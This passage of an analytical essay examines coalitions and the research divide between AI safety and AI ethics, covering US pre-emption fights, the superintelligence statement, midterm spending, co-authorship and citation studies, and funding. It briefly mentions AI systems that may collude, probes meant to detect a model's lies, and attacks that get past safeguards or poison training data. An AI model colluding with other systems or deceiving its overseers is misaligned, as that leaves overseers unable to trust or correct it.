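In November supporters of pre-emption tried again, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The letter organised by Demand Progress brought together the three ethics institutes, the two safety groups, trade unions, musicians, environmental groups, parents of children harmed online, and local opponents of data centres. The letter began with hiring, housing and policing, then turned to chatbots that had sexual conversations with children. It later warned of abuses that could range from rent decisions to "large-scale threats" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

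The partners therefore shared a message as well as a demand, but the message is mostly a list of dangers. It doesn't rank them or explain how one leads to another, and it never mentions extinction. A tenants' group and a biosecurity researcher could each find their own reason in it and ignore the rest. This is very close to the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommended. In December, legislators published a defence bill without the pre-emption clause.

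The campaign was also easy to join because its aim was to stop something. Suppose ten groups each want a different law, and a bill would forbid all ten. They can oppose the bill together without agreeing on which law is best. To pass a law of their own, they would have to agree on one.

President Trump then took up pre-emption himself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. At each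 step the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that had signed the November letter, said the government lacked the power to do this.

Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based largely on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the replacement, but it fits a prediction in the letter from Check My Ads that companies can defeat state laws by making them too expensive to defend.

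That letter targeted the draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Soon afterwards, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the draft, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

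Supporters said that the draft would stop states from regulating only how companies develop AI, and not how anyone uses it. The letter's signatories gave an argument against this distinction that both communities could use:

1. A state tells a company that its model may not help people to make a biological weapon, or may not turn down loan applicants because of race.
2. The company can reliably obey only by changing how it trains the model. Filters that check the output afterwards are a weak last line of defence.
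3. Training is part of development.
4. So a company can challenge almost any rule about a model's behaviour as a rule about its development.

The second step of the argument is weaker for some systems than for others. A bank, for example, can stop using a biased model, or have an employee review its decisions, without retraining it. Even so, if the argument is plausible often enough, companies can use it to occupy a state's lawyers for years.

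The industry has a reasonable case too. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That is a real difficulty, but Congress could settle it with a law on age checks. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

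### How a narrower bill could divide the coalition

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits, and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for minors.

The moratorium of 2025 threatened laws that each group supported. The FRONTIER Act would mainly restrict what states could add to laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would let states keep much of their power to regulate biased hiring software. An ethics organisation would have less reason to fight it, and a safety group might accept it if the federal rules were strong. Nothing suggests that the sponsors planned this. But a coalition united only by opposition to a bill can lose half its members when legislators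 remove the clause that affects them.

The coalition still has a reason to hold together. If courts read "developer" broadly, a company that builds hiring software might claim the same protection, so EPIC and similar groups have an interest in the wording even if they never think about runaway AI.

### Royals, broadcasters and the Pope's adviser

The Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

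Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two of the best-known broadcasters on the American right, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and Meghan Markle signed, as did Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple (O'Brien 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, also signed, according to Gizmodo.

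This time the partners shared a message, quoted by Gizmodo, with concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence" and lost civil liberties to national security and potential extinction. The letter about the defence bill covered an equally wide range, but here the dangers are all tied to one hypothetical technology, superintelligence. Someone who believes superintelligence is impossible would lose nothing by supporting a ban, because she thinks no one can build what it forbids. But by signing, she would endorse the framing that Bender and Gebru reject.

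Yet half of the demand should appeal to them, because a rule that nobody may build a technology until the public agrees is close to the justice-based view that people who bear a risk should decide whether to take it. Stuart Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. If he is right, the demand is much less radical than the headlines, but the signatories would still have to agree on who judges whether scientists have reached a consensus and how many citizens make up strong buy-in.

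### Who joined the pro-human declaration

Congress has not enacted such a prohibition, but some of the same people repeated the demand five months later in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration is dated to a meeting in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January 2026, and the institute announced it on 4 March (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

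Much of the declaration could have come from critics of AI safety. It says companies must be honest about what their systems can and can't do, which addresses Gebru's complaint about hype. It also says they must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them or use AI to avoid liability. The preamble attacks "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, much as Gebru and Torres do. Globaia, which published a digest of their paper on the TESCREAL bundle, signed the declaration, and so did Effective Altruism Estonia.

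But the declaration never mentions discrimination or bias, the subjects that AI ethics is best known for. It has seven principles on family, childhood and chatbots' effects on their users, and none on policing, hiring or the environment. The signatories may have thought that general words about liberty and accountability covered these subjects. It's also possible that they would have lost some of their conservative partners if the text had addressed racial bias. Either would help explain why AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society are not among the signatories, though they may not have refused to sign.

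Some people and groups close to AI ethics did sign. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, signed as an individual. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, TechEquity and Tech Justice Law also signed. But most of the coalition's breadth comes from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Christian and interfaith groups, and parents who campaign on child safety.

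These groups are also the main link between the two kinds of campaign. About twenty organisations signed both the declaration and the 2025 letter on the defence bill. They include the teachers' and actors' unions, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and several children's groups. People in AI safety and AI ethics who rarely deal with each other may therefore have the same allies, and a union that trusts both could ask them to support the same bill.

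The declaration's partners share a message about what AI should be for and say they want to build a better system of rules, but so far they have principles rather than rules. "Shared prosperity" and "no AI monopolies" are easy to endorse without specifying which tax to raise or which company to break up. The declaration is more specific about liability and testing chatbots before release, which would be easier to turn into bills.

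Its website also has a poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 72 per cent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harm and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe. Campaigners chose the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the two demands are almost equally popular, and most people who support one presumably support the other, even though the demands come from rival communities.

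### Money and data centres in the midterm elections

In 2026 AI became an election issue. Public First, a political fund whose donors include Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the opposite side. The figures are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

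Their best-known contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. Public First also backed Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI Act, who both won in November. So a fund with money from people in AI safety helped to elect the author of a law against algorithmic discrimination. That may have supported a shared cause more than a signature would.

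The overall results are harder to interpret. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the AI funds backed lost. Many other Republicans also lost, as Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a candidate's views on AI can't have been the only reason.

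Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Both communities contributed to this mood without having or needing a joint campaign, AI Now with its toolkit and safety donors with their money.

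An ethics organisation would have good reason to keep its distance from Public First. NDTV Profit describes both funds as "unabashed promoters of AI", backed largely by tech money. A group that accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture can't easily appear beside a fund that Anthropic supports, even when it likes the candidate the fund is backing.

### From blocking laws to writing one

The election changed what the coalition against pre-emption has to do. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor and let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus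 and plan to help write bills.

The signatories of the letter from Check My Ads asked for a federal floor, but somebody has to decide which of two laws protects people more. Suppose the federal law requires a yearly audit for dangerous abilities, and a state requires one every two years that also tests for discrimination. A safety group might call the federal law stronger, and an ethics group would probably prefer the state's. The two groups never had to settle this while both were only defending the state's right to act.

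The National Governors Association proposed a way around the problem in November. Washington would oversee risks of national and international scope, while states would govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia wants much the same. Each community could then lobby a different government for the laws it cares about most. But AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that a weak federal standard can work as a moratorium, so people in AI ethics can't ignore Washington. Safety groups can't ignore the states either, because so far the states have passed the laws. If a company has to stop its model from designing pathogens and from turning down loan applicants because of race, it may have to do both in the same round of training, whichever government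 wrote the rule.

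## How far apart the two research literatures are

Two organisations can sign the same letter to Congress without reading each other's work. We can trace contact between researchers more closely, because their papers name co-authors and cite the work they discuss. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used these records to count who writes papers with whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored how fully researchers in each field discuss the other.

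### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialise in ethics or security. Roytburg and Miller narrowed the collection down in steps:

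1. They kept papers with at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". This left 11,831.
2. A language model read each title and abstract and decided whether the main topic really was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and "mixed" if it matched both.
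4. They labelled each author in the same way, by adding up the scores of her papers.

The language model performed well. Two people checked 120 of its decisions and agreed with 109 and 113 of them, respectively. The safety and ethics labels are less reliable because they depend on vocabulary. "Explainability" is on the safety list, but someone who studies why a bank refused a loan would also use the word. "AI governance" is on the ethics list, so a paper about laws to prevent extinction could be labeled at least partly as ethics.

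Roytburg and Miller then drew a network that links any two people who have written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, calculated here as the share of links that join two authors from the same group. It was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about half of all links would be within a group.

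Roytburg and Miller conclude that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively in one field or the other. But they label 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors as mixed, meaning they don't work exclusively in either. They label 27 per cent as pure safety authors and 22 per cent as pure ethics authors.

Judging by the percentages, the calculation almost certainly used only two groups, with no third group for the mixed authors. Suppose 100 links run between the two groups. For 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links to stay within safety, there must be about 277 links between safety researchers. By the same reasoning, there must be about 214 between ethics researchers. That makes 491 links within groups out of 591, or 83.1 per cent, which is exactly the overall figure.

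Roytburg and Miller can't have dropped the mixed authors, either. A joint paper is on both authors' records, so someone with only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has only ethics papers. Without mixed authors, no link would cross the divide, and homophily would be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, presumably by which keywords that author used more, though they don't explain the rule.

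The 83.1 per cent is therefore the share of links between people who *lean* the same way, many of whom have also touched on the other field's subjects. The figure is also partly automatic. If Ana and Ben write a safety paper together, it counts towards both their labels, so they are more likely to end up in the same group whatever else they write. Roytburg and Miller found that the real figure was much higher than in networks where they had assigned the labels at random. But shuffling the labels also removes the automatic effect, so the real figure might be higher even if researchers didn't care about field when choosing co-authors. A fairer test would ignore the joint paper when labelling the two people who wrote it.

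The 51 per cent figure needs caution as well. One stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, so we can't infer that half of these people have worked seriously in both fields.

When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, instead of linking people, homophily fell to 71.2 per cent. For safety papers it was only 46.5 per cent, so more than half of their links led to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields.

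### How many steps apart

One step in the network links a researcher to a co-author, and two steps link her to a co-author's co-author. The table shows the share of all possible pairs of researchers that Roytburg and Miller could connect.

| Within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
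| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were shuffled at random, so the divide does make people harder to reach. But an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so some of the distance must come from loose connections within AI ethics. At seven steps, cross-group pairs are no longer significantly harder to connect than the average pair within a group.

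Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. However, when Roytburg and Miller kept the same network but randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the structure of the network and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. Similarly, if we divided the world's cities into two groups by tossing a coin, many air routes between the groups would still go through the same few airports.

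They call the connection extremely fragile because the top 1 per cent's share of these paths fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the share also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network. The 100 people they removed probably included all 46 in the top 1 per cent, in which case the share had to fall to zero.

The study may still understate the distance, because it leaves out preprints, where much of AI safety's newest work appears. The safety researchers it counts probably include many engineers who make models harder to trick and few of the people who write about extinction. *What holds AI safety together?* covers that community better. It uses 200 papers, picked by hand to represent what practitioners see as the field's canon, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. It covers only AI safety, but somebody could add a similar list of ethics papers and measure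 the distance again.

### How often researchers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include preprints. They compared 1,775 ethics papers, everything published at FAccT and AIES from 2018 to July 2025, with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They could not get the full text of 19 papers. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to read the rest and give each two scores.

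| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never addresses it | Stays within its own field, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both, but only in passing or as a method |
| 3 | Discusses its positions | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes it the central topic | Builds a joint definition, method or proposal |

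Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The four combinations of high and low give the four modes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe in their proposal for cooperation.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
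| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers are in the first row, "disengaged". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field's arguments, but a paper needs only two low scores to be put in that row, so the figure alone doesn't show that the fields are refusing to engage. About a fifth of the disengaged papers are about robustness, for example how to stop a camera from misreading a road sign with a sticker on it. Such papers may have no reason to mention discrimination, just as most papers on heart disease have no reason to mention teeth.

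Seventy-five per cent of ethics papers and 60 per cent of safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only briefly. Among ethics papers that refer to AI safety, 5.5 per cent confront it and 4.8 per cent are critical bridging. Among safety papers that refer to AI ethics, 0.9 per cent confront it and 5.4 per cent are critical bridging. The hostility in research papers therefore comes mostly from the ethics side, but only 32 papers in all are confrontational, and ethics researchers who discuss AI safety in depth write critical bridging papers nearly as often as confrontational ones.

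The dispute is harsher outside these papers. The ethics collection covers only the two conferences, so it leaves out the TESCREAL critique and DAIR's reply to the pause letter.

These results are compatible with the many mixed authors in the co-authorship study, because a researcher can write one paper on fairness and another on robustness without discussing in either how the two fields disagree.

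### Checking the language model's scores

To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. Agreement was mediocre. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

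Where they disagreed with the model, they read the reasons it gave and changed their own score if they found them convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the number of papers in the rarer modes fell to 163. The second set of human scores was no longer independent of the model's, so the rise in agreement doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. They may be, since the model could have picked up a relevant paragraph deep in a long paper that a tired human missed. The original, lower figures are a better guide to how often a fresh reader would agree with the model.

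We should therefore not rely much on the exact division between, say, coexistence and bridging. The broad finding is more reliable, because it's easy to recognise a paper that never mentions the other field. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model labelled disengaged. If just 1 per cent of all those labels were wrong, the model would have missed about 34 papers, enough to increase the 163 by about a fifth.

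### Problems that both fields already study

In a separate analysis, one of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and sorted the papers by the risks they address, using categories from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven risks that researchers in both fields study, though the two groups usually ask different questions about them.

| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
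|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can someone refused a loan get an explanation she can act on? | Can engineers monitor and control what happens inside the model? |
| Badly specified requirements | Where do people and the system misunderstand each other? | Does the objective the system learned match the one its designers intended? |
| Unreliable tests | Do the tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do the tests reveal dangerous or uncontrollable abilities? |
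| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did the company use stolen or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and how do the data affect its abilities? |
| Conditions that differ from the training data | Does the system remain fair? | Does the system still work? |
| Malicious use | Can people use it to impersonate someone or spread false health advice? | Can attackers get past its safeguards or poison its training data? |

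They also find overlap in five kinds of method: learning what people value, preventing misuse, working out the mathematics of AI systems, improving how people and AI work together, and explaining what a model does.

A shared subject gives the two fields a chance to work together, but often they don't. Moral reasoning appears in 31 per cent of the critical bridging papers, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with resistance to attacks, although both fields study it. Ethics and safety researchers are apparently more likely to debate whose values a chatbot should follow than to work together on repairing its safeguards.

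### Five openings for joint work

From the unchecked themes that another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, found in the 163 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh derived five openings:

- **What tests can prove:** both fields doubt that current tests of AI systems support the claims people base on them.
- **Safeguards that conflict:** besides the example of toxic text and bias, they cite a proof that it is harder to make a model both private and resistant to attack than to achieve either alone.
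- **Open models:** researchers could look for technical ways to limit misuse without leaving a few companies in control.
- **Many AI systems together:** systems that are safe separately may collude, or fail at the same time because they share a component.
- **Public oversight of a race:** most of the papers on this theme agree that competition undermines safety, but they disagree about whether companies and states can make credible promises to cooperate.

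Only six of the 163 papers deal with groups of AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers a year before the Hugging Face incident, so there may be more such papers by now.

They consider the first opening the largest. About three-quarters of the 163 papers touch on it, with nearly equal proportions in the two fields. On the safety side, they cite Levinstein and Herrmann's study of probes, small programs that use the numbers inside a language model to predict whether the model treats a statement as true. A reliable probe would be a kind of lie detector, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes might be detecting something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.

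Suppose we train a probe on true sentences like "Paris is in France" and false ones like "Paris is not in France". It could get every answer right just by looking for the word "not", and anyone who relied on that perfect score would wrongly think it could detect lies. Such a probe would classify the true sentence "Paris is not in Spain" as false.

Ethics researchers raise the same objection to other tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Eriksson and colleagues, who complain that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who point out that a test of a model's behaviour doesn't measure its effect on users. For instance, a company might show that its chatbot rarely insults anyone in a test and still not know whether lonely users come to depend on it.

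A joint team could draw up a procedure for both kinds of test. The testers would first write down what a good score is meant to establish. They would then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the name on a job application, or add a "not" to a true sentence in a way that keeps it true, and see whether the result changed. Finally, they would compare the test results with what happened when people used the system. The safety researchers would know more about how the model works inside, and the ethics researchers more about the people it affects. They could do this work without agreeing about extinction, or even about which test mattered more.

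Roytburg and Miller go further and propose a single benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. This would force developers to face any conflict between the two aims. But combining the two halves wouldn't help if each measured the wrong thing, so it makes sense to work out first what the tests can prove.

### Research papers and political alliances

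Neither study measures political cooperation. AI Now and Encode both signed the letter about the defence bill without needing to write a paper together first, and two people who write a paper on interpretability can still campaign on opposite sides of a moratorium. Neither collection covers campaign groups, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say theirs may miss fast-moving arguments on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where many people in AI safety write.

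Both studies also begin by sorting research into two fields, a division that Bristow and colleagues reject as an inaccurate model of the debate. A survey could avoid this by having researchers describe their own work and then say which laws they would support and whom they would refuse to campaign with. We would learn more about the prospects for a coalition from their answers than from counting co-authors.

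### A meeting place for both fields

Researchers who want to meet people from the other field can now join the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian affiliate, the association registered as a non-profit in November 2024 and held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. It has more than 2,000 members. Geoffrey Hinton gave a keynote at the conference by remote link, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has since become an affiliate.

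The association is a shared organisation, though it requires much less of its members than a joint campaign group would. It aims for better technical foundations for safe and ethical AI, and for enforceable rules that go beyond industry self-regulation. Gebru could support the second aim whatever she thought of Hinton's speech.

Researchers in the two fields can belong to the same association without working together. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the association's second conference, in 2026, and observed that the call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. This looks a lot like compartmentalised coexistence. They recommend joint tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and workshops where technical researchers and social scientists have to write papers together. Compulsory co-authorship might produce token partners, but mixed panels would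 at least require researchers in each field to judge the other's work. Anyone could check for progress by counting the papers in each year's proceedings that have authors from both fields.

A good part of the association's money comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute announced a grant of $1.85 million in February 2025 and another of $1.95 million in July 2026. Both are for general support, so the association can decide how to spend them, but an ethics researcher who distrusts the institute may hesitate to join an association it helps fund.

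## Funding, professional culture and mistrust

Money, working habits, reputation and old insults can keep people in AI safety and AI ethics apart even when they agree about a bill or about the risks. For example, an ethics researcher might stay out of an association because a safety organisation helps fund it. She need not be mistaken about anything, since she may know that the grant comes without conditions and still not want her colleagues to think she benefits from it.

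### Who pays for the work

Much of AI safety's charitable funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It developed alongside effective altruism, and most of the money it gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its grantees, 80,000 Hours, advises people on how to do good with their careers and has prioritised AI safety since 2016. According to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours*, an unaudited online compilation, 80 per cent of the group's funding of more than $10 million comes from Coefficient Giving.

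Companies and governments pay for safety work too. The same wiki reports that Anthropic pays its research fellows $2,100 a week and hires more than 40 per cent of them full-time. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) wrote that major companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. An ethics researcher who loses her job in such a cut will probably see safety as a rival, regardless of funding elsewhere.

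AI ethics funding comes from more scattered sources. The Ford Foundation supports DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League, universities pay many of the people who publish at FAccT and AIES, and companies have employed ethics teams, as Google did before Gebru and Mitchell left. Public research money goes to people on both sides and in between. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for example, acknowledge support from Britain's public research funder and from a programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by a former head of Google. Kasirzadeh also lists Google DeepMind as an affiliation. A reader could cite these ties to dismiss critical bridging as the industry's idea, but that wouldn't answer Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's arguments.

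Total funding for the two fields is hard to compare. A university doesn't record a philosopher's salary as spending on AI ethics, and a company can call ordinary reliability work "safety". People in AI ethics complain that resources are unevenly split, but Bristow and colleagues note that some in AI safety dispute this. Critics in AI ethics also think the safety side has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions.

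Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society said in an interview (Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. At $100,000 each, that would pay for about 100 people. Metcalf gave no source and is a critic of these groups, so the number needs checking. But even a much smaller programme would matter in an institution where few staff know much about AI.

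An alliance is risky for an organisation with only one big funder. Suppose two groups each have a budget of $10 million, and each loses its largest donor after signing a letter with people the donor dislikes. If that donor gave 80 per cent of the first group's budget, the group has $2 million left and probably closes. If the second group has five equal donors, it has $8 million left and cancels a project. The first group's director will therefore avoid partners who publicly attack her donor, even if the donor has never complained. A reader commenting on Transformer described the same pressure on individual researchers, who have to fit their vision to somebody willing to fund their lives. This is one person's account, but the incentive is plausible.

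An ethics organisation that takes a grant from a funder close to effective altruism might lose its allies' trust, even if it does exactly the work it had planned. It may have to refuse the money to keep its reputation.

Agreement about the dangers of AI wouldn't remove either problem, because the money would still come from the same people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how to design "funding-neutral spaces" for joint work, and leave the question open. Donors from both sides could pay into a common fund and let an independent panel choose the projects. Public research councils already do something similar, but they are slow and rarely pay for campaigns.

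### How AI safety became a community

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, asked how people in AI safety keep their community going. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities:

- **Online community-building:** web forums and career advice.
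- **Forecasting:** predictions about AI.
- **Research:** papers on AI safety.
- **Prizes:** competitions that pay for ideas or results.

They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and begin with an imaginary computer science student interested in ethics. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of humanity. The discussions persuade her to work on risks from AI. She gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends her evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. By then, her reading, her friends and her idea of a good career all come from the same community. People like her work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring the community's ideas with them.

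The student is a made-up example, but the training programmes exist. One of them, MATS, trains newcomers in alignment research. According to Longterm Wiki, it takes more than 100 people a year, and 78 per cent of its former trainees work on alignment.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and highlights its observation that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. Relying on trust saves time when people know each other, but an outsider can't tell whether members believe a claim because someone checked it or because they respect whoever made it.

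Ahmed told Hendrix that her group began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Some recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a term off from teaching. In her account, they thought of it as a grant like any other and didn't ask what project it served. Then Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community was gone within a year, but the community grew.

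That result counts against the simplest financial explanation, that people hold these views because a rich man pays them to. Ahmed also kept meeting people in effective altruist T-shirts and the like who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. Someone who belongs for that reason could lose friends by siding with the community's critics.

Ahmed is a critic herself, and the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents her as arguing that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community. Her study can show how urgency spreads among members, but not whether it is justified. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with people in the field, found them more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect.

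Ahmed and colleagues left AI ethics out of their study, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that equivalent research on AI ethics is "largely lacking". Career advice, prizes and tight circles of friends exist in many fields, so without a comparison we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just better studied.

Most of the evidence about ethics venues comes from people who had trouble with them. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. After a conference rejected Burrell's paper about power, she asked around and found others who could not find a venue for work on the same theme. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers, "even in interdisciplinary computing spaces", had often told the authors not to name power or had found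 them too negative about the community.

Burrell and Metcalf sought out papers with this problem, so their collection can't show how common it is. Reviewers may also have had other reasons to reject some of the papers. Burrell and Metcalf published the collection in the journal *First Monday*, and the contributors reviewed one another's work in a process designed to be supportive. The collection includes Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper by Gebru and Torres.

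A safety researcher could fairly object that sympathisers reviewed both, but safety researchers have done much the same on a larger scale. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, they left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Each side found existing reviewers unsympathetic and took its work to more receptive ones, which gave the other side a reason to discount that work.

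The communities also have different manners. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, reports anecdotes of safety people going to ethics conferences and asking researchers directly why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI. The safety people may have thought this a normal way to explore a disagreement, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated and trusted them less afterwards. More agreement about AI wouldn't solve this problem, but more practice at talking to each other might help. In 2023 people from both sides held informal sessions alongside FAccT and a workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley.

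### What counts as evidence

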